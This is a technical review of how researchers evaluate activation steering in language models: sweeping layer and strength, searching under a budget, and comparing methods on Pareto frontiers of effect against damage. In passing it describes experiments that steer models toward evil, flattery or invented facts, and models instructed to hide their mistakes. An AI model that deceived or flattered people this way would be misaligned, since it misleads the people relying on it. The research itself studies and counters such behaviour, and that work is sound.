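In the Eiffel Tower experiment, clamping worked better than addition, but the test used only the strength that had worked best for addition, so it doesn't show that clamping widens the useful range. In the same experiment, lowering the randomness of the model's word choice and penalising repeated tokens improved fluency without weakening the concept.

Combining features helped little. The experiment found 19 Eiffel Tower features and tried two of them together, then eight. Fluency and relevance improved, but the concept score fell slightly. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination of strengths because the scores were very noisy.

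More training data might also widen the useful range. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples could take a higher α before the text collapsed. However, the vectors also got shorter as they added examples, because the difference between the two sets of activations shrank. This would move the collapse to a higher α even if the ratio of the highest useful α to the lowest stayed the same. They also found that the size of this difference did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered (correlation −0.05). That test used average behaviour scores, so vector length could still help predict which strength to use.

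Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments provide stronger evidence, because they compare edits at the same coherence. They separate the benefit of a better vector from that of letting the strength vary between tokens. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three traits (evil, flattery and making things up):

| Edit | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at the coherence of prompted answers |
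| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means, one layer | 49.8 | 30.2 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 89.0 | 50.1 |
| Trained vector with per-token strengths, one layer | 98.8 | 74.7 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Trained vectors with per-token strengths, all layers | 99.2 | 96.4 |

With a minimum trait score of 60, the difference of means has no useful range under either coherence limit, while the single-layer edit with per-token strengths has a useful range under both. Under the coherence limit of 80, most of the improvement comes from the better vector. Under the stricter limit, per-token strengths add slightly more than the better vector. Training vectors for all layers gives most of the benefit even when every token gets the same strength. The pattern varies between models. On Qwen2.5-7B at a coherence of 80, the trained vector scored 71.6, slightly below the difference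 of means, and per-token strengths raised the score to 83.3. Heyman and Vandeputte used 20 test questions per trait.

Another approach edits only the tokens that seem to need it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave models instructions to hide their mistakes or to dismiss people in distress, then used edits to restore honesty or compassion. A linear probe set a boundary m along the steering direction v, which has length one. Their "mirror" edit changes only activations below that boundary:

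h ← h + 2α(m − v·h)v if v·h < m

At α = 1, this reflects the activation across the boundary. With the boundary at m = 2, an activation at −1 moves to 5, one at 1.9 moves to 2.1, and one at 3 stays where it is. Plain addition would move all three by the same amount. Their "target" edit also leaves activations above the boundary unchanged, but moves all the others to one chosen value.

The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B. Each edit uses its best setting among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence of the model with good instructions. Without any edit, the model scored 82.2 on MMLU.

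| Goal and edit | α | Honesty or compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty, plain addition | 4 | 75 | 89 | About 69 |
| Honesty, target | 36 | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Honesty, mirror | 4 | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |
| Compassion, plain addition | 2 | 78 | 87 | About 75 |
| Compassion, target | 24 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Compassion, mirror | 3 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

All six settings pass the coherence limit, but both uses of plain addition and the target edit for honesty would fail a limit of five points on MMLU. The target edit did badly on MMLU because many ordinary tokens, such as those in MMLU questions, also lay below the honesty boundary, so the edit changed them unnecessarily. The mirror edit did the least damage but also had the weakest effect, so its advantage may come partly from being gentler.

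Herbster and colleagues conclude that the target and mirror edits work over a wider range of settings than plain addition does. Coherence stayed more stable as they raised α, but the size of the change to the activations also stayed nearly constant, whereas it grew under plain addition. A wide range of α is weaker evidence of a wide useful range if raising α barely changes the dose. In the honesty results, both conditional edits did best at the highest α tested, so the upper limit of their useful range is unknown. Plotting the results against relative strength would give a fairer comparison.

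The conditional edits had a clearer advantage in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, coherence declined under plain addition but held up under the two conditional edits. A strength that works for a single answer can therefore be too high for a long conversation.

The choice of tokens also affects the lower edge of the useful range. When Herbster and colleagues applied plain addition only to the answer, the honesty score at the same layer and strength fell from 75 to 38. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) edited just one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. They used four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks, including refusing harmful requests and formatting answers to maths problems. These short edits often kept much of the effect of editing every token and reduced accuracy less. Some changed the format of a final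 answer that came after long reasoning.

An edit that covers few tokens usually needs a higher α. Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for how much higher, based on how much attention each edited token receives from later computation. For example, an edit of strength 0.1 might cover four tokens that receive 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the attention. Editing only the token with 40% would then take a strength of 0.1 × 100/40 = 0.25 to have about the same effect on the attention output. The useful range for a one-token edit can therefore be at higher values of α without being any wider.

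Zhu and Zhu tested additive edits only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. A useful range whose highest strength is five times its lowest could fall entirely between two of these values. Their results therefore show that short edits can do less damage, but not how precisely the strength of those edits has to be set.

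## Sweeping layer and strength together

The useful range of strengths depends on which layer the evaluator edits, so picking a layer first and a strength afterwards can miss the best combination, even if each choice looked best at the time.

### Why the best strength depends on the layer

Activations tend to get longer with depth, so adding a vector of length 8 in Llama 3.1 8B gives a relative strength of about 1.6 at layer 5, 0.53 at layer 15 and 0.27 at layer 30. The same edit would probably ruin the text at layer 5 and might do very little at layer 30.

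Relative strength corrects for length, but not for how much computation follows the edit. After an edit at layer 5 of a 32-layer model, 27 more blocks process the result. They can turn a small push into a coherent change of topic, cancel it, or magnify an error. An edit at the last layer acts almost directly on the scores for the next token. It can force particular words into the text, but the model has little computation left to fit them into a sensible sentence.

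Srivastav swept layer and strength together when switching models between languages. In a Qwen model with 24 layers, edits from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 and were weak around layer 12. Edits from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range of layers. The effective layers also differed between model families and language pairs, so an evaluator can't assume a good layer for one edit will suit another, even in the same model.

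### The grid and its cost

The most thorough method is to test every strength at every layer. The number of answers this takes is

layers × strengths × prompts × samples per prompt

Sweeping all 32 layers of a model at nine strengths above zero, with 50 prompts and four samples per prompt, produces 57,600 answers per concept. The unedited model adds only 200, because all layers share the same baseline. If a judge model scores each answer on three questions, it makes more than 173,000 judgements.

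Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report enough timings in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* to estimate how much computing time a sweep takes. They score each setting on 100 answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, generating those answers takes about five minutes on two GPUs, and judging them takes about 30 seconds on one, so each setting takes roughly 10.5 GPU-minutes. A full grid of 80 layers and nine strengths would have 720 settings and take about 126 GPU-hours per concept. Srivastav swept only some of the layers in the largest model for this reason.

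Testing every fifth layer takes 80% less compute, but it can miss a narrow range of good layers or land on a weak layer like layer 12.

Large grids also make lucky results more likely. Suppose 100 settings all succeed half the time, and the evaluator scores each on 10 independent answers. The best-looking setting will usually score 8 or 9 out of 10, although it is no better than the others. Retesting the top few settings on new prompts removes most of this error with little extra work.

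### How a layer scan can pick the wrong layer

A common shortcut is to scan all the layers at one strength, then vary the strength at the layer that did best. With 32 layers and nine strengths, this means testing about 40 settings instead of 288. The shortcut finds the best layer overall only if that layer is also the best at the strength used for the scan.

In this invented example, each cell gives the percentage of answers that mention the concept, followed by the percentage that mention it and are also coherent:

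| Layer | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 60 / 55 | 90 / 20 | 95 / 0 |
| 16 | 20 / 20 | 50 / 45 | 85 / 30 |
| 24 | 5 / 5 | 15 / 15 | 75 / 70 |

A scan at α = 8 that counts only mentions of the concept picks layer 8, where most of the answers are incoherent. Tuning the strength at that layer gives at best 55% usable answers. A scan at α = 8 that also checks coherence picks layer 16, which reaches 45%. Both scans miss layer 24, which gives 70% at α = 16 but looks useless at α = 8. Checking coherence removes the destructive settings, but it can't reveal a layer that needs a stronger edit.

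The effect measure can give broken text a high score. For example, an answer that repeats one Chinese character has a perfect share of Chinese characters. Very strong edits at the last layer of the small Qwen model made it answer in Chinese, but the answers were often repetitive. Srivastav therefore also measures repetition and token variety.

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, use a safer version of the shortcut. They steer models towards eight personality tendencies and measure each with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. At every layer, they test strengths from −1 to +1 times the activation's length. They then choose the layer with the largest gap between its highest and lowest scores and test finer steps of strength there. They discard any setting at which the model completes less than 80% of the task.

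This filter catches missing answers but not meaningless ones. Under the scoring formula, a model that answered at random would score about 50, and one that always chose the lowest option would score 30. The unedited models scored between 64 and 90, so an edit that only made them answer in one of these ways could produce a gap of 20 points or more. Increases are better evidence of control. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the score for extroverted feeling rose from 81.6 to 92.4 at the best positive strength, which neither random answers nor always choosing the lowest option would explain.

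An evaluator with a limited budget could test three relative strengths at every second layer, discard the incoherent settings, and then test nine strengths at each of the three best layers. For a 32-layer model, that takes 16 × 3 + 3 × 9 = 75 settings, about a quarter of the full grid of nine strengths at every layer. Keeping three layers makes it less likely that a close or noisy result in the first scan eliminates the best one.

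### Strength sweeps at earlier and later layers

For the AXBENCH benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested 14 strengths at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. With 500 concepts and 10 instructions per concept, this comes to 280,000 answers for each steering method. They set α to a chosen factor times the concept's highest activation.

As strength increased, the answers followed the instruction less well under every steering method. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but kept rising over most of the sweep at the later layers. Someone looking only at the concept score might conclude that later layers are better because they tolerate stronger edits.

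The overall scores, which also count relevance and fluency, point the other way. They run from 0 to 2 and use the best strength for each concept:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |

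All three methods did better at the earlier layer in both models. This may be because late edits push the concept's words straight into the output, which keeps the concept score high even when the answer no longer makes sense. The sweep may also have ended before the concept score began to fall at the later layers, because the same factor can be a different relative strength at each depth. With only two layers per model, the results can't show which layer is best.

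### Searching under a budget

Robertson and colleagues searched over layer and strength together, with a fixed number of trials. In each trial, they tested one combination on 100 questions and scored it by averaging a concept score and a coherence score, both from 0 to 100. They tested 20 concepts, including humour, hedging and the Golden Gate Bridge, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

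The search method, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, uses earlier results to choose each new trial. It divides the combinations tried so far into good and poor groups, then favours combinations that resemble the good group more than the poor one. On Gemma 3 27B, it overtook a fixed grid of 39 combinations after about 15 trials on average.

They also found a way to predict good layers before steering anything. For each concept, they collect 500 pairs of prompts, one asking for the concept and one asking for its opposite. At each layer, they subtract one activation from the other at the last token of the prompt, which gives 500 difference vectors. The layer's alignment is the average cosine between all pairs of these vectors. If û₁ to û_N are the difference vectors scaled to length one, the alignment equals

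(N‖m‖² − 1) / (N − 1)

where m is the average of the û vectors. With N = 500, this is almost exactly the squared length of m. If the differences all point the same way, m has a length of one and the alignment is 1. If they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and the alignment is close to 0.

Layers with high alignment were more likely to produce a strong concept effect at some strength. The steering vectors come from activations averaged over the model's answers. These worked better for steering than the activations used to measure alignment, but were worse at predicting which layers would work well. Both sets come from the same runs, so measuring alignment takes little extra compute.

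Robertson and colleagues then compared a search over all layers with one over the 15 best-aligned layers. Each search had 50 trials and chose from nine strengths. Restricting the layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by about 40%, from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average. The reduction in trials was largest on Llama 3.3 70B, at 42.7%, because that model has the most layers to rule out.

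The percentage makes this saving look larger than it is. At 10.5 GPU-minutes per trial, running 5.5 fewer trials saves about one GPU-hour per concept, while replacing the full grid of 720 settings with any 50-trial search saves about 117 GPU-hours. The alignment saves computing time only if evaluators decide in advance to run fewer trials, because they don't know during a search when the search has reached 95% of its eventual best.

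The restriction noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, alignment was highest at early layers, but the unrestricted search found its best settings at layers 24 and 25. The restricted search could not test those layers and scored 46 to 48, while the unrestricted search scored 53 to 59.

In cases like this, the alignment at the end of the prompt has little relation to the alignment over the answers. When the correlation between the two across layers is below 0.2, Robertson and colleagues also include the 15 layers with the highest alignment over the answers. This rule cut failures from eight to four, though they tested it on the same 60 cases where they had found the problem.

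The best layer and strength varied by concept, so no single default would suit them all. On Llama 3.3 70B, a professional tone worked best at layer 5 with a strength of 1, while frequent references to charts worked best at layer 45 with a strength of 3. For a few concepts, the best strength was 4.5, the top of the main search range, so an even stronger edit might have scored higher.

Some concepts took longer to tune because their direction depended on the question. Robertson and colleagues measure this dependence by dividing the average cosine between difference vectors from the same question by the average over all pairs. A high ratio means the concept's direction changes from one question to another, so a single vector can only approximate the direction for each. The ratio correlated at 0.44 with the number of trials needed and at −0.46 with the best score found, so it accounts for only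 about a fifth of the variation in each.

The best setting also depends on which model judges the answers. When three judge models scored the same answers from the 39-combination grid, the same combination scored highest with all three for only nine of the 20 concepts. For four concepts, the top combination was different for each judge. The best scores still tracked each other closely across judges, which suggests that many concepts have several combinations of similar quality.

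### When the best layer depends on the task

A layer can work well for one effect of a concept and fail for another, as Lindsey (2025) found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect a concept edit that adds a vector for a word such as "bread". In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought and then named the right concept.

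Lindsey tested strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through each model, with 50 trials per combination. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the edit was applied about two thirds of the way through the network, where it succeeded on about 20% of trials. Strengths 2 and 4 were roughly tied. With 10 successes in 50 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 33%, so small differences between neighbouring settings could easily be due to chance.

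At still later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without first reporting an injected thought. If the sweep had counted every mention, a different layer might have scored best.

In another experiment, researchers put an unrelated word into the model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident, but adding the word's vector to earlier activations made it more likely to say the word was intentional. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, and the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts was ineffective.

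Lindsey computed each vector at the layer where it was added, so a layer might give poor results because it represents the concept badly or because an edit there has little effect on later computation. The sweep can't separate these explanations.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. They tested Qwen3-235B at 15 layers and five strengths, for 15 × 5 × 821 = 61,575 trials. The main analysis of Llama 3.1 405B covers eight layers and four strengths, for 26,272 trials.

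In Qwen, reports of an injected thought peaked at 53.9% at layer 30, but correct naming of the thought peaked at 13.9% at layer 70. In Llama, both peaked at layer 30, at 31.7% and 12.9%. These percentages exclude incoherent answers, and Qwen's coherence dipped sharply between layers 65 and 75. If only 30% of the answers at layer 70 were coherent, 13.9% of the coherent answers would be about 4% of all answers. A layer can therefore look best in a sweep that excludes incoherent answers even though it makes most answers incoherent.

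A high detection rate can also come from a tendency to answer yes. Lederman and Mahowald showed the edited model a conversation with another model and asked whether the other model had received an injected thought. The conversation contained no evidence of one, yet at many layers the edited model said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. It showed little sign of this bias on simple factual questions, so an evaluator who used only those as a control would have missed it.

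The researchers therefore focused their later tests on layers and strengths where the model rarely answered yes to questions about the other model. Even there, the edit affected answers to unrelated questions. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it could feel hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

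## Pareto frontiers between effect and damage

A sweep over layers and strengths gives the evaluator dozens of settings, each with a score for the intended effect and usually several for damage. One setting is rarely best on every score. The evaluator can still rule out many settings before deciding how much damage to accept, because each of them is worse than some other setting on every score.

### Dominance and the frontier

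One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the settings that no other tested setting dominates. In this invented sweep, a judge model scores three qualities from 0 to 2:

| Strength | Concept presence | Relevance | Fluency | On the frontier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Yes |
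| 4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | No |

Strengths 6 and 8 both dominate strength 10 because they score higher on all three measures. From 0 to 8, each increase in strength adds more of the concept but reduces relevance, so none of those five settings dominates another.

Strength 0 is on the frontier although it has no effect, and strength 8 is on it although its text is poor. Being on the frontier only means that no other tested setting improves one score without lowering another. The frontier therefore depends on which settings the evaluator tested. If an edit at another layer scored 1.4, 1.5 and 1.4, it would dominate strength 6, which would no longer be on the frontier.

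The curve that a sweep traces can include settings that the frontier leaves out. If we plot relevance against concept presence and join the points in order of strength, the curve runs out to a concept score of 1.5 and then folds back to 0.9. The frontier excludes the fold. Some curves in Heyman and Vandeputte's persona tests also fold back, with the trait score and coherence falling together, which they attribute to setting α too high. The raw curve is still worth plotting because it shows how close a setting is to the fold. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey of one way to score frontiers, distinguishes the undominated settings from the scores they achieve. A plot usually shows only the scores, so the evaluator has to label each point with its layer and strength so that others can reproduce it.

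Dominance becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. A setting that is strictly best on even one measure is always on the frontier, so with a dozen noisy measures, chance can put most settings on it. Evaluators therefore often combine the damage measures first. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* plots the effect against the lower of two scores, fluency and adherence to the prompt. For the invented sweep, the resulting quality scores are 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.3, 0.7 and 0.1. Taking the lower score prevents fluent text from making up for an irrelevant answer, which an average would allow.

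For a probe-guided edit in a classifier, the two axes could be the share of wrong predictions the edit corrects and the share of right predictions it breaks. In the earlier invented test on 1,000 images, the edit corrected 30% of the wrong predictions and broke 2.5% of the right ones. This result gives one point on the curve, and repeating the test at other values of λ would trace the rest.

### When two frontiers cross

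If one method's frontier lies above another's everywhere, the comparison is easy. Often the two cross. Let method A be the sweep above, and let an invented method B reach concept scores of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 at quality scores of 1.9, 1.8, 1.4 and 0.8. The best concept score each can offer depends on the lowest quality the evaluator will accept:

| Lowest quality accepted | Method A | Method B |
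| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

B is better for someone who needs good text, and A for someone who mainly wants the concept.

Hypervolume reduces each frontier to one number. The evaluator fixes a reference point with poor scores on every measure, then computes the size of the region that lies between that point and the frontier. With two measures, the region is an area. With a reference point of zero concept and zero quality, method A's area is

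0.3 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 1.3 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 2.26

Each term is the best available concept score multiplied by the range of quality limits over which that score is the best. Method B's area is 2.09, so A ranks higher. But almost half of A's area comes from quality limits below 0.7, where the text has little use. If the reference point has a quality of 1.0 instead, A's area is 0.82 and B's is 0.91, so B ranks higher.

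According to *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013), the main reason to use hypervolume is that a set of solutions that dominates another always gets the higher value. A higher value doesn't prove dominance, since A beat B in the first calculation without dominating it. The values can also be highly sensitive to the reference point, and any solution outside the region it defines counts as zero, according to *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026). The usual practice in that field is to put the reference point slightly beyond the worst scores on the frontier. For a concept edit, the damage limit is a more natural choice because it excludes text too damaged to be acceptable.

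*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) uses an area score of this kind. For each coherence limit c, they take the highest trait score among the settings with coherence of at least c, then average these scores over all limits from 80 to the highest coherence that every method can reach. In the invented example, averaging over quality limits from 1.0 to 2.0 gives 0.82 for A and 0.91 for B. These equal the areas because the range has a width of one.

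Izawa and colleagues compared five places in a block to apply an edit, including the residual stream and a set of three attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. They tested six personas in each of two models, both adding and removing the trait. Editing the three heads scored highest in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 on Llama 3.1 8B. For adding humour to Qwen, the heads scored 60.7, while the residual stream at the end of the same block scored 17.8. But for making Llama invent facts, the heads scored 38.5, compared with 56.3 for the residual stream just after the attention step.

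Izawa and colleagues chose an area as their measure partly because steering frontiers are "often non-monotonic and intersect". Strictly, only the raw curves can be non-monotonic, since removing the dominated points leaves a frontier on which more effect always means more damage. Their step-by-step method removes these points.

The same experiments show how much a frontier depends on the damage measure. For every persona except the one that invents facts, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where coherence had collapsed. A plot of trait score against MMLU would have made the strongest edits look almost harmless.

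### Comparison at equal damage

A simpler way to compare methods is to adjust each one until it does the same amount of damage, then compare the effects. Heyman and Vandeputte do this with a binary search over α from 0 to 10. At each step, they measure average coherence at the midpoint of the range. If coherence is above the target, they keep the upper half of the range; otherwise, they keep the lower half. They stop when the range is narrower than 0.01, which takes about ten halvings.

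Suppose the target coherence is 80 and coherence at α = 5 is 55. The search moves down to α = 2.5 (coherence 88), up to 3.75 (74), down to 3.13 (82), and up to 3.44 (78). If the trait scores at the last two strengths are 70 and 78, interpolating to a coherence of exactly 80 gives a trait score of 74. The search assumes that coherence falls steadily as α rises. A noisy measurement near the target can send it into the wrong half of the interval.

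Interpolation also gives a different answer from a step-by-step envelope. For method A at a quality limit of 1.6, the envelope gives a concept score of 0.8, from strength 4, because strength 6 does not meet the limit. Interpolation gives 1.0, assuming that some strength between 4 and 6 would reach that score and still meet the limit.

The target can decide which method wins. These are the trait scores for the edit with per-token strengths, averaged over the same three traits as before:

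| Model | One layer, coherence 80 | One layer, prompting's coherence | All layers, prompting's coherence | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.1 | 66.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8 | 74.7 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the single-layer edit scores higher on the trait than prompting, 98.8 to 95.7, but its text is less coherent. At the same coherence as prompting, the edit scores 21 points lower. The edit at coherence 80 and the prompt are both on the joint frontier, because the edit produces more of the trait and the prompt produces more coherent text.

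The all-layer edit beats prompting at equal coherence on all three models. On the two Llama models the margin is about one point, which is weak evidence with so few test questions.

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested the all-layer edit on AXBENCH, where a combined score, the harmonic mean of three ratings, hides a similar trade:

| Model and method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
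| Gemma 2 2B, prompting | 0.72 | 1.76 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 2B, all-layer edit | 1.06 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompting | 1.06 | 1.86 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B, all-layer edit | 1.20 | 1.74 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

The edit has a higher combined score than prompting on both models, but it doesn't dominate prompting on either. It brings in more of the concept, while prompting produces more relevant and slightly more fluent text.

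Researchers can also fix the effect and compare the damage. Aparin and Gaintseva set each fixed-strength edit to reach the same average concept score, then compared perplexity. This suits a user who needs a known amount of the concept, such as replies that are always in French.

A method may have no setting that meets the target. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, one method had no acceptable strength for one of five traits at a quality limit of 90 on a Gemma model, so its average covers only the other four. Dropping the hardest trait inflates a method's average. For example, a method that gains 30 points on each of four traits and can't be used on the fifth has an average gain of 30 if the fifth is left out, but 24 if it counts as zero.

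Different starting points also make models hard to compare. In the same study, the unedited Llama model scored 16.5 for emotion and the unedited Gemma model 23.2, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* averages percentage increases across models instead of raw scores. A drawback is that a 10-point gain then counts as 61% on Llama but 43% on Gemma.

### Success against coherence in 2024

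Bhalla and colleagues drew curves of this kind in 2024 for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They steered the models towards ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an edit as successful if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the 30 tokens that followed, and used Llama 3.1 8B to judge coherence.

Besides SAE features, probes and steering vectors, Bhalla and colleagues tested two "lens" methods. The logit lens uses the model's output matrix to convert an activation into scores for possible next tokens. They raised the score for a word such as "coffee" and converted the scores back into an activation. The tuned lens adds a trained linear step to this conversion.

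The lens methods had the best curves among the edits. When coherence stayed within about one point of the unedited average, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. A caption in the paper gives this margin as one standard deviation. Asking for the topic in the prompt did better than every edit on the three models that could follow instructions.

Bhalla and colleagues plotted coherence against two different horizontal axes, and the change reversed part of the ranking. The lens methods had the worst coherence at a given relative strength, because even small edits harmed the text. They had the best coherence at a given level of success, because the other methods needed much larger edits to introduce the topic. An evaluator who plotted damage only against dose would have rejected the better methods.

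The test favoured the lens methods in some ways. The topics were words or short phrases, which are what a lens reads and writes, and the scoring counted topic words, so an answer that just repeated one got full marks. On three harder concepts (religious language, gendered language and writing in French), no edit did well across models, and the logit lens couldn't be used for French. Answers were only 30 tokens long, so repetition had little time to build up. The short length may also have understated how well prompting works, because prompted answers sometimes take longer to reach the topic.

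### SteerScope's comparison of 23 methods

The broadest comparison so far is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They built a test suite called SteerScope and used it to compare 23 methods on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Nineteen of the methods edit activations, two are forms of prompting, and two are forms of fine-tuning. For most methods, they used 500 concepts with 144 training examples each, and they tested up to 14 strengths.

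SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how strongly the concept appears, from 0 to 2, and eleven measure damage:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency, scored by a judge model
- accuracy on MMLU, on school-level mathematics, on a set of language-understanding tasks, and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions
- success at following precise formatting instructions
- two measures of social bias from BBQ
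- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

The last three metrics cover performance in other languages, the amount of training data a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

To draw a frontier, Yang and colleagues combine the eleven damage metrics. They divide each metric's loss by the width of its scale and average the results with equal weight:

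combined damage = (1/11) Σ (loss on metric j / width of scale j)

A loss of 0.4 on the 0-to-2 fluency scale and a loss of 20 points of accuracy each count as 0.2. Improvements count as negative losses.

On both models, no activation edit at any tested strength had a stronger concept effect than prompting without also doing more combined damage. The all-layer edit from Heyman and Vandeputte raised concept presence by 1.20 points with combined damage of 0.11 on the smaller model, and by 1.30 points with combined damage of 0.12 on the larger one. Edits trained on the desired outputs generally had better effect-damage curves than differences of means, SAE features and other methods that don't train the edit.

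Prompting doesn't dominate every edit, however. The all-layer edit has a stronger effect than the main prompting method, so both are on the frontier. Yang and colleagues' results are also consistent with Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that the same edit beat prompting at equal coherence. Yang and colleagues counted eleven kinds of damage, while Heyman and Vandeputte matched the methods only on coherence and told their judge to ignore whether an answer was correct.

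Some weak edits improved damage metrics. On the smaller model, a few raised MMLU accuracy, and reversing the direction of those edits removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If a weak edit adds some of the concept and improves every damage metric, it dominates the unedited model, so strength 0 isn't always on the frontier.

### Results in other languages

Yang and colleagues then asked whether an edit tuned in English works on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They kept each method's strength at the value with the highest average combined score in English. For most methods they used 50 concepts, with 20 translated instructions per concept, and they measured changes from the unedited model in the same language. The last column shows how much of the English gain in the combined score remained:

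| Model and method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, others | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, others | Gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 2B, all-layer edit | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| 2B, trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 66% |
| 2B, difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
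| 9B, prompting | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 95% |
| 9B, all-layer edit | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 96% |
| 9B, trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 61% |
| 9B, difference of means | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 88% |

The edits usually still expressed the concept in other languages, but they did more damage there than in English. On the smaller model, the difference of means had the same effect in the other languages as in English but reduced relevance more than twice as much. Relevance losses were larger outside English for 11 of the 13 methods with a meaningful English gain on the smaller model, and for 14 of 15 on the larger one. A strength that just meets a damage limit in English may therefore exceed it in Korean, so the evaluator would have to repeat the sweep in each language users will write in.

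The share of the gain that remains can be misleading when the original gain was small. A linear probe kept 123% of its gain on the larger model, the highest share, but its English gain was only 0.21 points, compared with 1.18 for the all-layer edit.

### How well the conclusion about prompting holds up

Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, so Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven damage metrics and recalculated every point. When all combinations of weights were equally likely, prompting was unbeaten in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one, meaning that no other method did better on both effect and damage. When the draws favoured weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. The conclusion is robust for someone who cares about many kinds of damage, but less so for someone who cares about only one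 or two.

Changing the weights can't fix problems with the metrics. An edit that destroyed one ability and left the other ten intact would have combined damage of only 0.09, less than that of the all-layer edit. Dividing by the width of the scale also gives some tests little influence. A model that gets 55% on a four-option test can lose only about 30 points before it is guessing, while fluency can fall by nearly its whole range. Garbled text might even improve an edit's score, because an answer that makes no sense is unlikely to count as compliance with a harmful request.

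The ranking of methods changes with the damage metric, especially on the smaller model. The ranking by refusal of harmless requests was quite different from the rankings by most other metrics. Some edits also beat prompting on individual abilities. An evaluator with a specific use in mind would do better to look at the curves for the relevant metrics than at the average.

Both models are small, come from one family and date from 2024. *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains a separate network to generate steering vectors, used only Gemma 2 2B and lists this as a limitation because larger models follow instructions better. Better instruction-following would favour prompting, but edits can also improve with model size. Between the 2B and 9B models, the relevance loss in English fell from 0.11 to 0.04 for prompting and from 0.48 to 0.20 for the all-layer edit. Two models are too few to show which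 method will improve faster as models get larger.

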